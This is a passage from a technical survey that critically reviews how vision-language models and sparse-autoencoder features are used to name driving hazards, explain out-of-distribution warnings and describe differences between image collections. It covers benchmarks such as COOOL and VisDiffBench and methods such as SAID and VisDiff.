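Step 3 removes hazards that one model may have invented, but it also removes real hazards that only one model noticed. Step 4 sets its threshold relative to each crop's own scores, so every crop matches at least one description, even if no description fits. CLIP made a similar mistake when it labelled the cart "car".

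Shriram and colleagues also extended the benchmark to create COOOLER, which adds a label such as "Cat" and a full description such as "A cat crossing the road" for each video. They removed watermarks and reduced noise and blur. They score a generated description by the cosine similarity between its text embedding and that of the human description.

Two metrics summarise the similarity scores. The Similarity Average Metric (SAM) averages all the scores for each video, then averages over the videos. The Balanced Extremes Similarity Metric (BESM) replaces each video's average with the midpoint between its highest and lowest scores. Both were 0.3922. They may agree to four decimal places because they are always equal for a video with only one or two descriptions.

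The average similarity of 0.39 is hard to interpret because the system sometimes produced no output, which lowered the score. A system could get the same average by scoring 0.39 on every video, or by scoring 0.78 on half of them and producing nothing for the rest. Shriram and colleagues say their system describes hazards well when it detects them, but they do not report a score for those videos alone. They define a successful detection as a similarity above 0.80, but do not report how many videos met that threshold or how often CLIP found the correct box.

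Some hazards were missing from the output because one of the models missed them or did not rate them as dangerous enough. Others were missing because the matching step skips crops less than 175 pixels wide or high. Shriram and colleagues partly defend this, citing a video in which the labelled hazard is a small piece of debris on an exit ramp that the driver does not take. Leaving out that debris seems reasonable, but a size limit also excludes dangerous objects that are still far away.

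### Small objects and late names

More than 10,000 of COOOL's annotations cover less than 50 by 50 pixels. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision and Language* that many hazards are below that size, or visually indistinct, when the driver begins to react. If a model shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels across to 224, a common input size, an animal 50 pixels wide becomes about six pixels wide. Cropping the frame first avoids this loss, but enlarging the crop cannot restore detail that the camera did not record.

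Greer and colleagues tested CLIP on whole frames from COOOL, without boxes. They subtracted each frame's similarity to a phrase like "normal driving scene" from its similarity to a hazard phrase, and flagged the frame if the difference passed a threshold. They divided the time that was both flagged and hazardous by the time that was either. This overlap was 0.67 for low visibility, which affects most of the picture, and 0.53 for animals, but only 0.23 for road debris. The researchers suggest that small objects get lost when the model shrinks the image. Emergency scenes scored 0.04, perhaps because a single frame cannot show that a light is flashing. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same labelled videos.

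There is little time to name a hazard, as a rough calculation shows. If a camera with a 90-degree view records frames 1,920 pixels wide, an animal one metre across covers 50 pixels at a distance of about 19 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. The animal reaches 175 pixels, the minimum width in Shriram and colleagues' matching step, at 5.5 metres, or 0.4 seconds before impact.

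The challenge entries do not face this time limit. Picek and colleagues take the five largest crops from the whole video, so the name often depends on frames recorded after the driver reacted. Duong and Gomez-Krämer give more weight to large crops, which has a similar effect. The organisers' baseline captions an object as soon as it identifies the object as a hazard. Its naming score was 0.009, though it also used a weaker method. COOOL's reaction labels would allow a fairer test, in which a system names the hazard using only the frames before the driver reacts. None of these entries reports such a score, so there is no good evidence that they would name hazards correctly in time.

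A car can brake for an object without knowing its name. The name matters more when the right response depends on what the object is. For example, a car can safely drive over a plastic bag but not a rock. Even then, waiting for a language model to name the object leaves the car less time to act. Names produced too late to act on can still help people search recorded video and investigate incidents.

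### Hazard judgments when the image changes

A hazard judgment is also less useful if a little blur can reverse it. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, tested this with CLIP on 2,000 road images. The study gives CLIP a set of hazard phrases H, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and a set of safe phrases N, such as "a clear lane ahead". With s(x, t) for the cosine similarity between image x and phrase t, the hazard score is

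$$\Lambda(x)=\max_{h\in H}s(x,h)-\max_{n\in N}s(x,n)$$

A positive Λ means "hazardous". In a hypothetical example, if the best hazard phrase has a similarity of 0.24 and the best safe phrase has 0.23, Λ is 0.01, and a small change in either similarity can change the classification.

Richards altered each image in seven ways, at five levels of severity, and counted how often the verdict changed. The table shows the results for five of the seven alterations, as percentages of images.

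| Alteration | Verdict changed | Safe to hazardous | Hazardous to safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower resolution | 5.9 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Fog | 10.8 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Low light | 15.4 | 3.4 | 12.0 |
| Part of image covered | 17.8 | 15.3 | 2.5 |
| Motion blur | 24.2 | 4.2 | 20.1 |
| Average of all seven | 14.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 |

Motion blur mostly caused missed hazards, whereas covering part of the image mostly caused false alarms. The best-matching hazard phrase stayed the same in only 31% of images after motion blur, compared with 95% after fog. So a system that reported this phrase would often name a different hazard after blurring, even when its verdict on whether a hazard was present didn't change.

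Richards also measured how far each alteration moved the image embedding. This distance correlated fairly well with the change in Λ for JPEG compression (rank correlation 0.71) but poorly for covered images (0.27). An engineer who monitors only the embeddings could therefore miss some changes that matter for safety.

The study calls the two kinds of reversal false positives and false negatives, but it compares each verdict with CLIP's verdict on the original image, not with a human label, so some reversals may have corrected a mistake. It also tests CLIP's scores rather than a VLM that writes text, so the rates may not apply to systems like Molmo. Wording can matter too. When Greer and colleagues replaced one pair of construction-zone phrases with another, the combined score fell from 0.56 to 0.31.

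### Incident reports in 2COOOL

In the follow-up challenge, described in *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), systems have to write a short report of what happened in each incident and why, instead of naming a hazard. The roughly 700 videos come from COOOL and two other dashcam collections. The organisers suggested first working out when the incident happens, what kind it is, who is involved and how severe any crash is.

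Yokoi, Sasaki and Yamaguchi (2025) came second among 29 teams on the open leaderboard with *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos*. Giving whole videos to a vision-language model (VLM) took a lot of compute, and the model often missed the critical event. Their final system captions every tenth frame, and a language model uses the captions to estimate when the incident occurs. Large VLMs then write several reports from the frames around that moment, and another language model merges the reports into one.

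The leaderboard score is the average of three measures of agreement with reference texts: SPICE, METEOR and CIDEr-D. The winner scored 0.1518, and Yokoi and colleagues scored 0.1498. A true report can lose points by using different words from the reference, so these scores do not mean that 15% of the reports were correct. Small gaps between scores are also not very informative. Yokoi and colleagues had three people compare pairs of reports from different versions of their system, without telling them which version had produced each report. The raters showed no significant preference between the versions that scored 0.1449 and 0.1498, a larger gap than the one between first and second place.

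Yokoi and colleagues found most of their reports accurate, though some confused left and right. That mistake changes only one word and may barely affect the score, but it could reverse an account of who drove into whose path. Each video took a few minutes to process on eight high-end GPUs, which is acceptable for investigating an accident but far too slow to help a driver avoid one.

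## Describing the internal features behind an out-of-distribution warning

The VLMs that named hazards in dashcam video described the pictures themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what a classifier responds to in an image. Its method, SAID, compares the features that the image activates inside the classifier with those that are normal for the predicted class. A VLM names the features in advance, so a warning can come with a list of words.

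### How SAID scores an image

SAID leaves the classifier unchanged. The preparation uses only the classifier's own training images.

1. Choose several layers of the classifier, from fairly early ones to the last. The main experiments use four.
2. Run the training images through the classifier and record each chosen layer's activations, the numbers it passes on.
3. Train one SAE per layer to rebuild these activations from a sparse code. These SAEs keep the k most active features and set the others to zero.
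4. For each layer, average the codes of all training images in a class. For 1,000 classes and four layers, this gives 4,000 mean codes.

When a new image x arrives, the classifier predicts a class ĉ, and the SAE for each layer l produces a code z<sub>l</sub>. SAID takes the cosine similarity between this code and the predicted class's mean code, μ<sub>ĉ,l</sub>, and averages over the set of layers L:

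$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}$$

SAID flags the image if S falls below a threshold. The table shows an invented example with two layers of four features each. The classifier labels both new images "car".

| Layer and its features | Mean code for "car" | Ordinary car | Horse-drawn cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: round shapes, shiny surfaces, grey ground, brown texture | (3, 3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 3, 1) |
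| Late: wheels, headlights, road, fur | (4, 3, 2, 0) | (5, 3, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 2, 4) |
| Similarity, early layer | | 0.982 | 0.734 |
| Similarity, late layer | | 0.973 | 0.552 |
| Score S | | 0.978 | 0.643 |

An engineer can also work out which features lowered the cart's late-layer similarity, which was 0.552. Without "fur", it would be 0.824. With headlights at the usual strength of 3, it would be 0.753. So the unexpected fur contributed more to the warning than the missing headlights.

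This calculation explains the warning but not the label, since SAID never changes anything inside the classifier to find out what caused its output.

### Detection results

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on two ImageNet classifiers. One was a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a series of patches, and the other was ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. They compared SAID with seven other detectors that work on an already trained classifier. The unfamiliar images came from eight datasets. Four contain photographs of objects, plants and animals, and the other four contain textures, handwritten digits, small pictures of clothes, and X-rays from COVID-19 patients.

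The table gives average AUROCs, with the averages for each group of four calculated from the published results for the individual datasets.

| Network and unfamiliar images | SAID | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, all eight datasets | 0.924 | 0.894 |
| ViT, photographs | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| ViT, textures, digits, clothes, X-rays | 0.976 | 0.939 |
| ResNet-50, all eight datasets | 0.896 | 0.893 |
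| ResNet-50, photographs | 0.806 | 0.833 |
| ResNet-50, textures, digits, clothes, X-rays | 0.987 | 0.984 |

On the ViT, SAID's lead of three points comes almost entirely from images that look nothing like ordinary photographs. On photographs, such as one of a horse-drawn cart, SAID is about level with the best alternative on the ViT and behind the simple MaxLogit baseline on ResNet-50. On SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble those in ImageNet, SAID on the ViT had an FPR95 of 83.8%, so it accepted most of the unfamiliar images. The main reason to use SAID for new objects would therefore be its descriptions rather than its detection.

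Karmacharya and colleagues also tested covariate shift with three variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C contains artificially damaged photographs, ImageNet-ES varies the lighting and camera settings, and ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions of the classes. SAID again had the highest average AUROC on both networks, by a smaller margin on ResNet-50.

### Which layers show the shift

Using earlier layers as well as the last one raised SAID's AUROC on every dataset. The most informative layer varied, with Textures and ImageNet-C images standing out most in earlier layers of the ViT. In a two-dimensional map of the codes, damaged images clustered by type of damage at layers 4 and 7 but largely overlapped with ordinary images in the last layer. This makes sense, since by the last layer a classifier should have discarded much of what distinguishes a foggy car from a clear one.

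Karmacharya and colleagues suggest that comparing layers can show whether a shift is low-level damage, a new kind of content, or both. This would give a rough description of the shift before anyone names a feature. But in their results, both NINCO (photographs of unfamiliar objects) and ImageNet-R (pictures of familiar classes) stood out most in the last layer. An engineer who saw low similarity only in the last layer could not tell a new object from a drawing of a familiar one.

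Detectors without SAEs can also use earlier layers. A nearest-neighbour detector, which compares an image with stored training examples, gained more from them than SAID did, though SAID still scored higher overall. *Sparsity as a Key* also uses a top-k SAE for detection, but applies it to the single vector that a ViT uses to summarise the whole image.

### How the features get their names

For each feature, SAID collects the 25 training images that activate it most and gives them to a VLM, GPT-5.5, which describes what they have in common. The paper's example figure and prompt instead use a grid of nine images. The prompt includes the strength of each activation and three sample answers, such as "white and brown dogs" and "spiders on a spider web". Features in later layers tend to get more abstract names. Some features never activate, so they get no name.

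SAID names the features before it receives the unfamiliar image. When it is given the image of the cart, it looks up the names of the most active features and might return "wheels, road, fur". Because the VLM never processes this image, it cannot add its own interpretation of the picture or correct a name that does not fit.

The names cover only a small part of what goes into the score. In the later layers of the ViT, each SAE keeps 384 of its 2,048 features active, but Karmacharya and colleagues examine the names of only the top three. In the cart example, "fur" was both the most active feature in the late layer and the main reason for the low similarity, but with hundreds of active features, these could easily be two different features. To explain a warning, the system should list the features that lowered the score most, including those that are normal for the class but missing from the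 image.

### Do the named features fit the image?

Karmacharya and colleagues took 200 familiar images from 40 classes and 200 unfamiliar ones for each type of shift. GPT-5.5 received each image with the names of its most active features and judged whether each name could apply. The researchers then calculated concept agreement, the share of names that fit, and layer agreement, the share of layers in which at least one of the top three names fits. For example, if two of the three names fit in the first of four layers, one fits in the second and none fit in the others, concept agreement is 3/12, or 25%, and layer agreement is 50%.

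The names fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones in every layer, under both types of shift. The gap was larger in later layers. Karmacharya and colleagues caution that a mismatch in a late layer may result from something that went wrong earlier.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the test is weak evidence that the names are accurate. GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged the names, so it may repeat its own mistakes. It was prompted to reject only names that clearly did not fit, so vague names like "grid or mesh-like patterns" can easily pass.

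The result is also a problem for anyone who wants a description of the image, because the names fit least well on unfamiliar images, which are the ones that trigger warnings. SAID's words are therefore best read as a description of the classifier's features. If the system lists "fur" for a picture without fur, the mismatch is useful, but someone has to look at the picture to notice it.

A clinician did this kind of looking for Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*. Their detector, CAPS, also uses SAE features, but it changes the classifier's internal state. It takes the 20 features that are most active on average for the predicted class and combines their directions into one vector v of length 1. It then adds this vector, multiplied by a strength β, to the last-layer representation h and measures the change in the raw class score ℓ:

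$$\Delta\ell=\ell(h+\beta v)-\ell(h)$$

A familiar image should already contain the typical features of its class, so adding more of them should change the score only a little. CAPS flags images whose score changes a lot. Its AUROC was 0.937 on retinal scans, compared with 0.902 for the best of twelve other detectors, and 0.953 on tissue slides, compared with 0.947 for the best other detector. On images of the digestive tract it reached 0.796, below the best result of 0.841. Chhetri and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, since 2,400 images may have been too few for the SAE to learn good features.

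The clinician, who worked blind, described what the images that most activated each feature had in common. These included recognisable anatomy, such as the opening of the appendix, and visible signs such as bile. The clinician also picked out unfamiliar images that the classifier had confidently put in the same class, and noted that they lacked the shared pattern. This check is more independent than having a VLM judge the names it gave. But it involved one expert, Chhetri and colleagues report no success rate, and they chose the unfamiliar images because the feature was almost inactive on them.

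### New objects in familiar words

Suppose an animal classifier labels a shaggy carpet "sheepdog", and its most active features are named "fur" and "floor". An engineer can learn from these names that the classifier's features respond to the carpet much as they do to a dog's coat, but not that the object is a carpet. If the training images contained few carpets, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) probably has no feature for them, and the names can only describe patterns that were common in those images.

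The word "fur" has at least two possible explanations here. The classifier may represent the carpet as fur. Or the feature may respond to any dense, fibrous surface, and the VLM called it "fur" because all 25 of the feature's strongest examples were animals. In that case the feature responded correctly and the name is too narrow. An engineer could tell these explanations apart by checking whether the feature also responds to pictures of other carpets, grass and brushes.

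A VLM that looks at the image could supply the missing word, "carpet". Combining it with "fur" from SAID would make a better warning than either word alone, because the engineer would know both what the object is and what the classifier may have mistaken it for.

### Earlier explanations of detectors

SAID builds a detector from features that already have names. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2022) addresses the harder task of explaining an existing detector without relying on its internal workings. The method learns a set of directions in one layer of the classifier, called concepts, and scores each image on every concept. A small network then rebuilds the layer's activations from these scores alone, and the rest of the classifier and the detector run on the rebuilt activations. If the warnings stay the same, the concepts contain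 the information the detector needs.

Their measure of this is detection completeness. With A for the detector's normal AUROC and A<sub>c</sub> for the best AUROC it can reach from the concepts, it is

$$\eta=\frac{A_c-0.5}{A-0.5}$$

If a detector's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.86 when it has only the concepts, its completeness is 0.36/0.40, or 0.90.

Choi and colleagues tested five detectors attached to a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, using pictures of places as the unfamiliar images. Concepts learned only to explain the classifier preserved nearly all of its accuracy (classification completeness of at least 0.977) but left out much of what triggers the detectors' warnings (detection completeness of 0.671 to 0.774). When the training also rewarded reproducing the detector's scores and separating flagged images from accepted ones, detection completeness rose to between 0.943 and 0.973.

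Choi and colleagues use Shapley values to choose which concepts to show. These values measure how much completeness rises on average when a concept joins a set of others. For images labelled "collie", the two most important concepts were "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The detector failed to flag one picture from the places dataset because its score for furry dog skin was as high as a normal collie's. The picture did contain fur, and Choi and colleagues call such errors understandable mistakes. The detector did flag a photograph of a horse that the classifier had labelled "collie". The horse was also unusual compared with the horses in the training data, so they suggest adding horses of more colours.

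Unlike SAID, this method needs a collection of unfamiliar images for training. In return, it tests whether the concepts are enough to reproduce the warnings. It does not test whether the names fit the concepts, since completeness would be the same if "furry dog skin" were called "striped cushion". Choi and colleagues consider a study with users the ultimate test of an explanation but did not run one.

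### Whether the features stay faithful under shift

An SAE learns its features from familiar images, but explaining a warning requires it to describe an unfamiliar one. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that under shift, a model's activations may lie mostly along directions other than those in the SAE's dictionary, the set of directions from which it rebuilds activations. They call the distance between the dictionary's directions and those of the shifted activations the faithfulness gap.

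In the simplest case, the dictionary has a single direction and the new activations all point 30 degrees away from it. The dictionary can represent only the part of each activation that lies along its direction, so it misses a quarter (sin² 30°) of the squared length. Lim and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the avoidable part of this loss grows with the square of the gap.

For the cart, the missing part could be the most interesting, because the dictionary may not cover whatever the classifier computes about the cart but never computed about familiar vehicles. SAID uses only the SAE's encoder, which produces the code, and does not check how well the code rebuilds the activations. It would therefore return "wheels, road, fur" without indicating how much the list leaves out.

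Lim and colleagues' correction rotates the dictionary towards the new activations and then refits it, using about 2,000 unlabelled examples. They tested it on language models, using newer web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to induce false answers as the shifted data. To measure faithfulness, they removed the 32 most important features and recorded how far the model's score for its output fell. A larger fall means the features mattered more to the model. For an SAE on GPT-2 Small, tested with the misleading prompts, the fall grew from 1.134 to 1.303 after the correction. For the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, it grew only from 0.789 to 0.794.

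Closing the gap alone does not ensure faithfulness. In a test on GPT-2 with a related kind of dictionary, rotation alone removed the gap, but the faithfulness measure fell from 0.74 to 0.44. It rose to 0.96 only when refitting followed the rotation.

The correction leaves the encoder alone, so the same features activate with the same strength and SAID's output would not change. It does change the direction each feature stands for, and therefore the feature's apparent effect on the model. In one example, where GPT-2 had to predict the word "American", three features appeared to lower the scores of nationality words relative to other words before the correction and to raise them afterwards. So an explanation based on the active features can reverse even when the list of features stays the same.

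Lim and colleagues did not test vision models, so the size of this problem for SAID is unknown. Researchers could measure it by comparing the reconstruction error of SAID's SAEs on activations from unfamiliar and familiar images, and by testing whether removing the named features changes the classifier's output.

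## Describing how two collections of images differ

SAID explains warnings about individual images. When a company replaces a camera or the season changes, thousands of images can shift together, though each may look unremarkable alone. The engineer then needs to know what the new images have in common that the old ones lack. Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022) posed this task in *GSCLIP* and called it dataset explanation. Statistical tests at the time could show that two collections differed, but not how.

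### Testing a sentence against its negation

GSCLIP first generates candidate sentences about the main object in the images, such as a cat. A rule-based generator inserts a dataset's labels into templates, and the language model GPT-2 completes openings like "a photo of a cat that". A selector then scores the candidates with CLIP, without further training.

1. Pair each sentence with its negation, for example "a photo of a cat with grass" and "a photo of a cat without grass".
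2. Embed both sentences and every image in the two collections.
3. Subtract the negation's embedding from the sentence's. The result is a direction that should run from "no grass" to "grass". Project every image onto it.
4. Compare the projections of the two collections with a t-test. Keep the sentences with a p-value below 0.05 and list them from the lowest p-value up.

With e for an image's embedding, t for the sentence's and t̃ for the negation's, the projection is

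$$P=\lvert e\cdot(t-\tilde t)\rvert$$

The t-test compares the gap between the two collections' averages with the spread within each collection. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same source. A small p-value for "with grass" suggests that the amount of grass differs, but doesn't show which collection has more. The absolute value can also hide a difference, because it makes projections of 0.02 and −0.02 equal.

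Zhu and colleagues tested the selector on 100 pairs of collections from MetaShift, which sorts natural photographs by main object and context. Both collections in a pair showed the same object, such as cats indoors and cats outdoors. Given only label-based candidates, about 66 per object, the selector ranked a correct sentence first for 30% of the pairs (Acc@1) and in the top five for 63% (Acc@5).

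A sentence counted as correct if it contained the label of either collection, so most lists probably had two right answers. If so, a random order would reach about 3% and 15%, and the selector did far better. On a second dataset, where the collections differed in an attribute of the object, the scores were 34% and 71%. But there were only 14 candidates on average, so a random order would reach roughly 14% and 60%, which puts the 71% only about 11 points above chance.

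### Chance differences among thousands of candidates

Label-based candidates are available only for annotated datasets, and they include the right answer by design. In a more realistic test, Zhu and colleagues added the 3,700 most probable GPT-2 sentences for each object. Acc@5 on MetaShift fell to 46%, or 54% when synonyms of the labels also counted as correct.

A list this long creates a multiple-testing problem. Suppose none of the 3,700 sentences describes a real difference. Each still has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so on average 185 will pass. Overlapping candidates make the false results more convincing, because if "with grass" passes by chance, "on a lawn" probably passes too, which looks like confirmation.

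Sorting sentences by p-value helps when the collections really differ, because a large real difference usually has a much smaller p-value than a chance one. If the collections don't differ, some sentence still ranks first, and with 3,700 independent tests its p-value would average about 0.0003. That looks like strong evidence to anyone who doesn't know how many sentences were tested.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure corrects for testing many candidates at once. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/m, and accepts the first k results. For independent tests, the expected share of false results among those accepted is then at most q. With 3,700 candidates and q at 10%, a result accepted on its own would need a p-value below 0.00003.

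Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, applied this correction to descriptions of how two collections of texts differ. They also used one half of each collection to suggest differences and the other half to test them. People then checked 21 descriptions against samples from the second half, and 13 passed with q at 10%. That error rate applies only to the 21, which the researchers had picked from 3,296 partly because they seemed likely to pass.

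The human judgments also showed how much a model's scores can overstate a difference. In all five examples that Zhong and colleagues present in detail, the model's estimate was larger than the human estimate. For example, one difference was in how often two groups of airline reviews mentioned a lack of legroom. The model's estimate was 0.38, and the human estimate was 0.16. A correction for multiple tests cannot remove this error, because it assumes the model's scores are accurate.

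### Proposing from samples and ranking on the full collections

GSCLIP's generators produce sentences without any information from the images being compared. An earlier method for text, which Zhu and colleagues describe as concurrent work, generates its candidate descriptions from the data. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 five texts from each collection and had it complete a sentence about the difference. They repeated this with other samples to produce 60 candidates. A second model, the verifier, checked each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and the method returned the five best.

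In 76% of 54 test tasks, at least one of those five descriptions meant the same or nearly the same as a human's. For one dataset, the researchers' system reported that spam had more hyperlinks than normal messages. To test whether links caused a classifier trained on that dataset to label messages as spam, they gave it ten of their own messages with links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none of them after they removed the links.

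They suggested that the same approach could work for images. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed it into a system called VisDiff in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, presented at CVPR in 2024. The task, which they named set difference captioning, is to write a description that is true more often of images in collection A than of those in collection B. In VisDiff, a proposer suggests descriptions from small samples, and a ranker scores them on all the images.

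1. Draw 20 random images from each collection.
2. Have BLIP-2 write a short caption for each.
3. Give the 40 captions to GPT-4, marked by collection, and have it list ten concepts that are more likely to be true of A.
4. Repeat with new samples until there have been three rounds, and pool the candidates, up to 30 in all.
5. Use CLIP to compute the cosine similarity of every candidate with every image in both collections. Drop candidates whose similarities do not differ significantly between A and B in a t-test at 0.05.
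6. Rank the remaining candidates by AUROC, with the images from A as the positive cases.

The table shows a small invented example of the ranking step. Collection A contains four new pictures from the traffic camera, and B contains four of the training pictures. The fourth column gives the number of pairs, out of 16, in which the image from A has the higher similarity.

| Candidate | Similarities in A | Similarities in B | Pairs won by A | AUROC |
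|---|---|---|---|---|
| a street at night | 0.27, 0.26, 0.25, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 | 15 | 0.94 |
| cars in fog | 0.28, 0.25, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.18, 0.17 | 12 | 0.75 |
| a horse-drawn cart | 0.30, 0.17, 0.15, 0.14 | 0.19, 0.18, 0.16, 0.13 | 8 | 0.50 |
| traffic on a road | 0.26, 0.25, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.28, 0.27, 0.23, 0.21 | 7 | 0.44 |

"Traffic on a road" fits all eight pictures, so it cannot separate the collections. The horse-drawn cart is a real difference, but it appears in only one new picture. That picture has the highest similarity in the table, but it ranks higher only in the four pairs that include it, so ranking by AUROC tends to place rare differences low.

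VisDiff looks only for what is more common in collection A. An engineer has to swap the collections and run it again to find out what has disappeared from the new images.

CLIP also needs much less computation here than a VLM that answers questions. With 30 candidates and 10,000 images, CLIP encodes 10,030 items, and the similarities are then quick to compute. A VLM would have to answer 300,000 questions of the form "Does this image contain ...?".

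The t-test in step 5 offers only limited protection against false differences. With 30 false candidates, one or two would pass on average even if the test images were independent of the proposals. But the proposals are based on some of the same images. When each collection has 100 images, GPT-4 may receive captions of up to 60 of them before the ranker tests its proposals on all 100. Holding back half of the images for testing, as Zhong and colleagues did with texts in 2023, would avoid this overlap.

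### VisDiffBench and its judge

To compare designs, Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, which has 187 pairs of image collections with a known difference. For 150 of the pairs, GPT-4 wrote two contrasting phrases and the researchers collected the top 100 Bing results for each. These pairs are split equally into easy, medium and hard. One easy pair contrasts dogs playing in a park with cats playing in a park, a medium one contrasts SUVs with sedans on a road, and a hard one contrasts men wearing Rolex watches with men wearing Omega watches. The other 37 pairs mostly test changes of style, contrasting ordinary ImageNet photographs with renditions from ImageNet-R or with synthetic variants from a set called ImageNet*.

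Many correct descriptions use different words from the reference, so Dunlap and colleagues had GPT-4 score each proposed difference. GPT-4 is given the proposed difference and the descriptions of both collections, but no images. It gives 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. For example, if collection A shows dogs in the snow, "animals in the snow" scores 0.5 because it is too broad.

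A method's Acc@k is the best score among its top k descriptions, averaged over all pairs. If the first five descriptions for a pair score 0.5, 0, 1, 0 and 0, that pair contributes 0.5 to Acc@1 and 1 to Acc@5. Because partly right descriptions score 0.5, an Acc@1 of 0.61 could mean that half of the first descriptions were fully right and another 22% partly right, not necessarily that 61% were right. Acc@5 also overstates how useful a method is, since someone still has to pick the right description out of five.

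On 200 proposed differences, the judge's scores correlated at 0.80 with the average of four human annotators. The other automatic measures were much worse. BLEU-4, which counts shared word sequences, reached 0.14, and the older GPT-3.5 as judge reached 0.62. The 0.80 correlation is good evidence that the judge can compare methods, but it does not rule out scores that are consistently too high or too low. Individual scores can also be wrong. For green and red apples in a basket, "green apples" received only 0.5.

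The judge's verdicts are only as reliable as the reference descriptions. Three people examined each pair, and on average they accepted 96% of the references as correct, but only 76% matched a difference they had written themselves. Some of the hard pairs may not differ visibly, such as glasses of Merlot and Cabernet Sauvignon, or orchestras playing Baroque and Classical music. If a system describes another real difference between the photographs, such as the lighting, the judge marks it wrong.

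Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that VisDiffBench includes no differences in image quality or in the size and position of objects, which are the differences an engineer with a new camera would care about. A newer benchmark in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) is closer to such uses because it compares objects in driving data.

### What worked on the benchmark

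The table shows the main results on the hard pairs and on the pairs from ImageNet-R and ImageNet*. "Grid" means the VLM received all 40 sampled pictures as one large image.

| Proposer | Ranker | Hard, Acc@1 | Hard, Acc@5 | Style, Acc@1 | Style, Acc@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on BLIP-2 captions | CLIP | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4V on a grid | CLIP | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
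| LLaVA-1.5 on a grid | CLIP | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Subtracted BLIP-2 embeddings | CLIP | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 on BLIP-2 captions | LLaVA-1.5, from the images | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 on BLIP-2 captions | Vicuna-1.5, from captions | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Dunlap and colleagues chose the combination in the first row for VisDiff. They write that it consistently beat proposers that work from the images, but this is too strong, because GPT-4V had a higher Acc@1 on the easy pairs and the style changes and matched it on the medium pairs. Its lead of 0.04 on the hard pairs amounts to only two of the 50 pairs.

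These scores are now mostly of historical interest because much stronger VLMs have replaced the ones in the table. The comparison of rankers is more likely to remain useful. Without any ranker, the same proposals scored 0.54 and 0.68 on the hard pairs, so checking them on all the images helped. The choice of ranker also mattered, since both rankers that gave yes-or-no answers did worse on these pairs than no ranker. A yes-or-no answer puts a faint match and a clear one in the same category, and Dunlap and colleagues think CLIP did better because its scores are continuous.

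Captions lose information that the language model cannot recover. VisDiff missed the difference between buttercream and fondant cupcakes because the captions were too general. Similarly, if the captions never mention fog, GPT-4 is unlikely to propose it. More detailed captions do not necessarily help. Captions from LLaVA-1.5, which were about ten times as long, lowered the hard scores to 0.51 and 0.70. GPT-4 also sometimes described the captions instead of the pictures, as when it proposed "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption".

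CLIP adds its own errors to the ranking. It handles positions badly, so it tends to score phrases like "a plant to the left of the couch" too low. Small changes in wording can also change the similarities a lot. For birds and airplanes in the sky, it ranked "Images of seagulls in flight" above the more general "birds in flight". Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to a few extreme similarities, but that is doubtful because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The more specific phrase may have matched more of the pictures better.

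### Why subtracting embeddings often fails

The fourth row of the table is for a system that works without captions. It averages the embeddings of the 20 images from each side, subtracts one average from the other, and has BLIP-2's language model turn the difference into words. The subtraction should cancel out anything the two sides share.

This works when A has something extra. Suppose, much more tidily than in a real model, that an embedding has four numbers, for an everyday scene, clipart style, a cat and a dog. Clipart of everyday scenes minus photographs of the same scenes gives

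$$(1,1,0,0)-(1,0,0,0)=(0,1,0,0)$$

which is a reasonable embedding for "clipart". The style changes in VisDiffBench mostly have this form, because both collections show the same classes of object. Subtraction reached 0.68 and 0.85 on them.

Cats in a park minus dogs in a park gives something else:

$$(1,0,1,0)-(1,0,0,1)=(0,0,1,-1)$$

Subtraction cancels out the scene as intended, but it leaves an embedding with a cat component and a negative dog component. No picture has such an embedding, so the decoder wasn't trained on any like it, and its output may have little to do with cats. Most of the other 150 pairs also replace one thing with another. Subtraction scored 0.48 and 0.69 on the easy pairs but 0.12 and 0.23 on the hard ones.

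GSCLIP also subtracts embeddings, but it subtracts one text embedding from another and only measures images along the resulting direction. The words already exist, so it doesn't need a decoder to turn the difference into text.

### ImageNet and ImageNetV2

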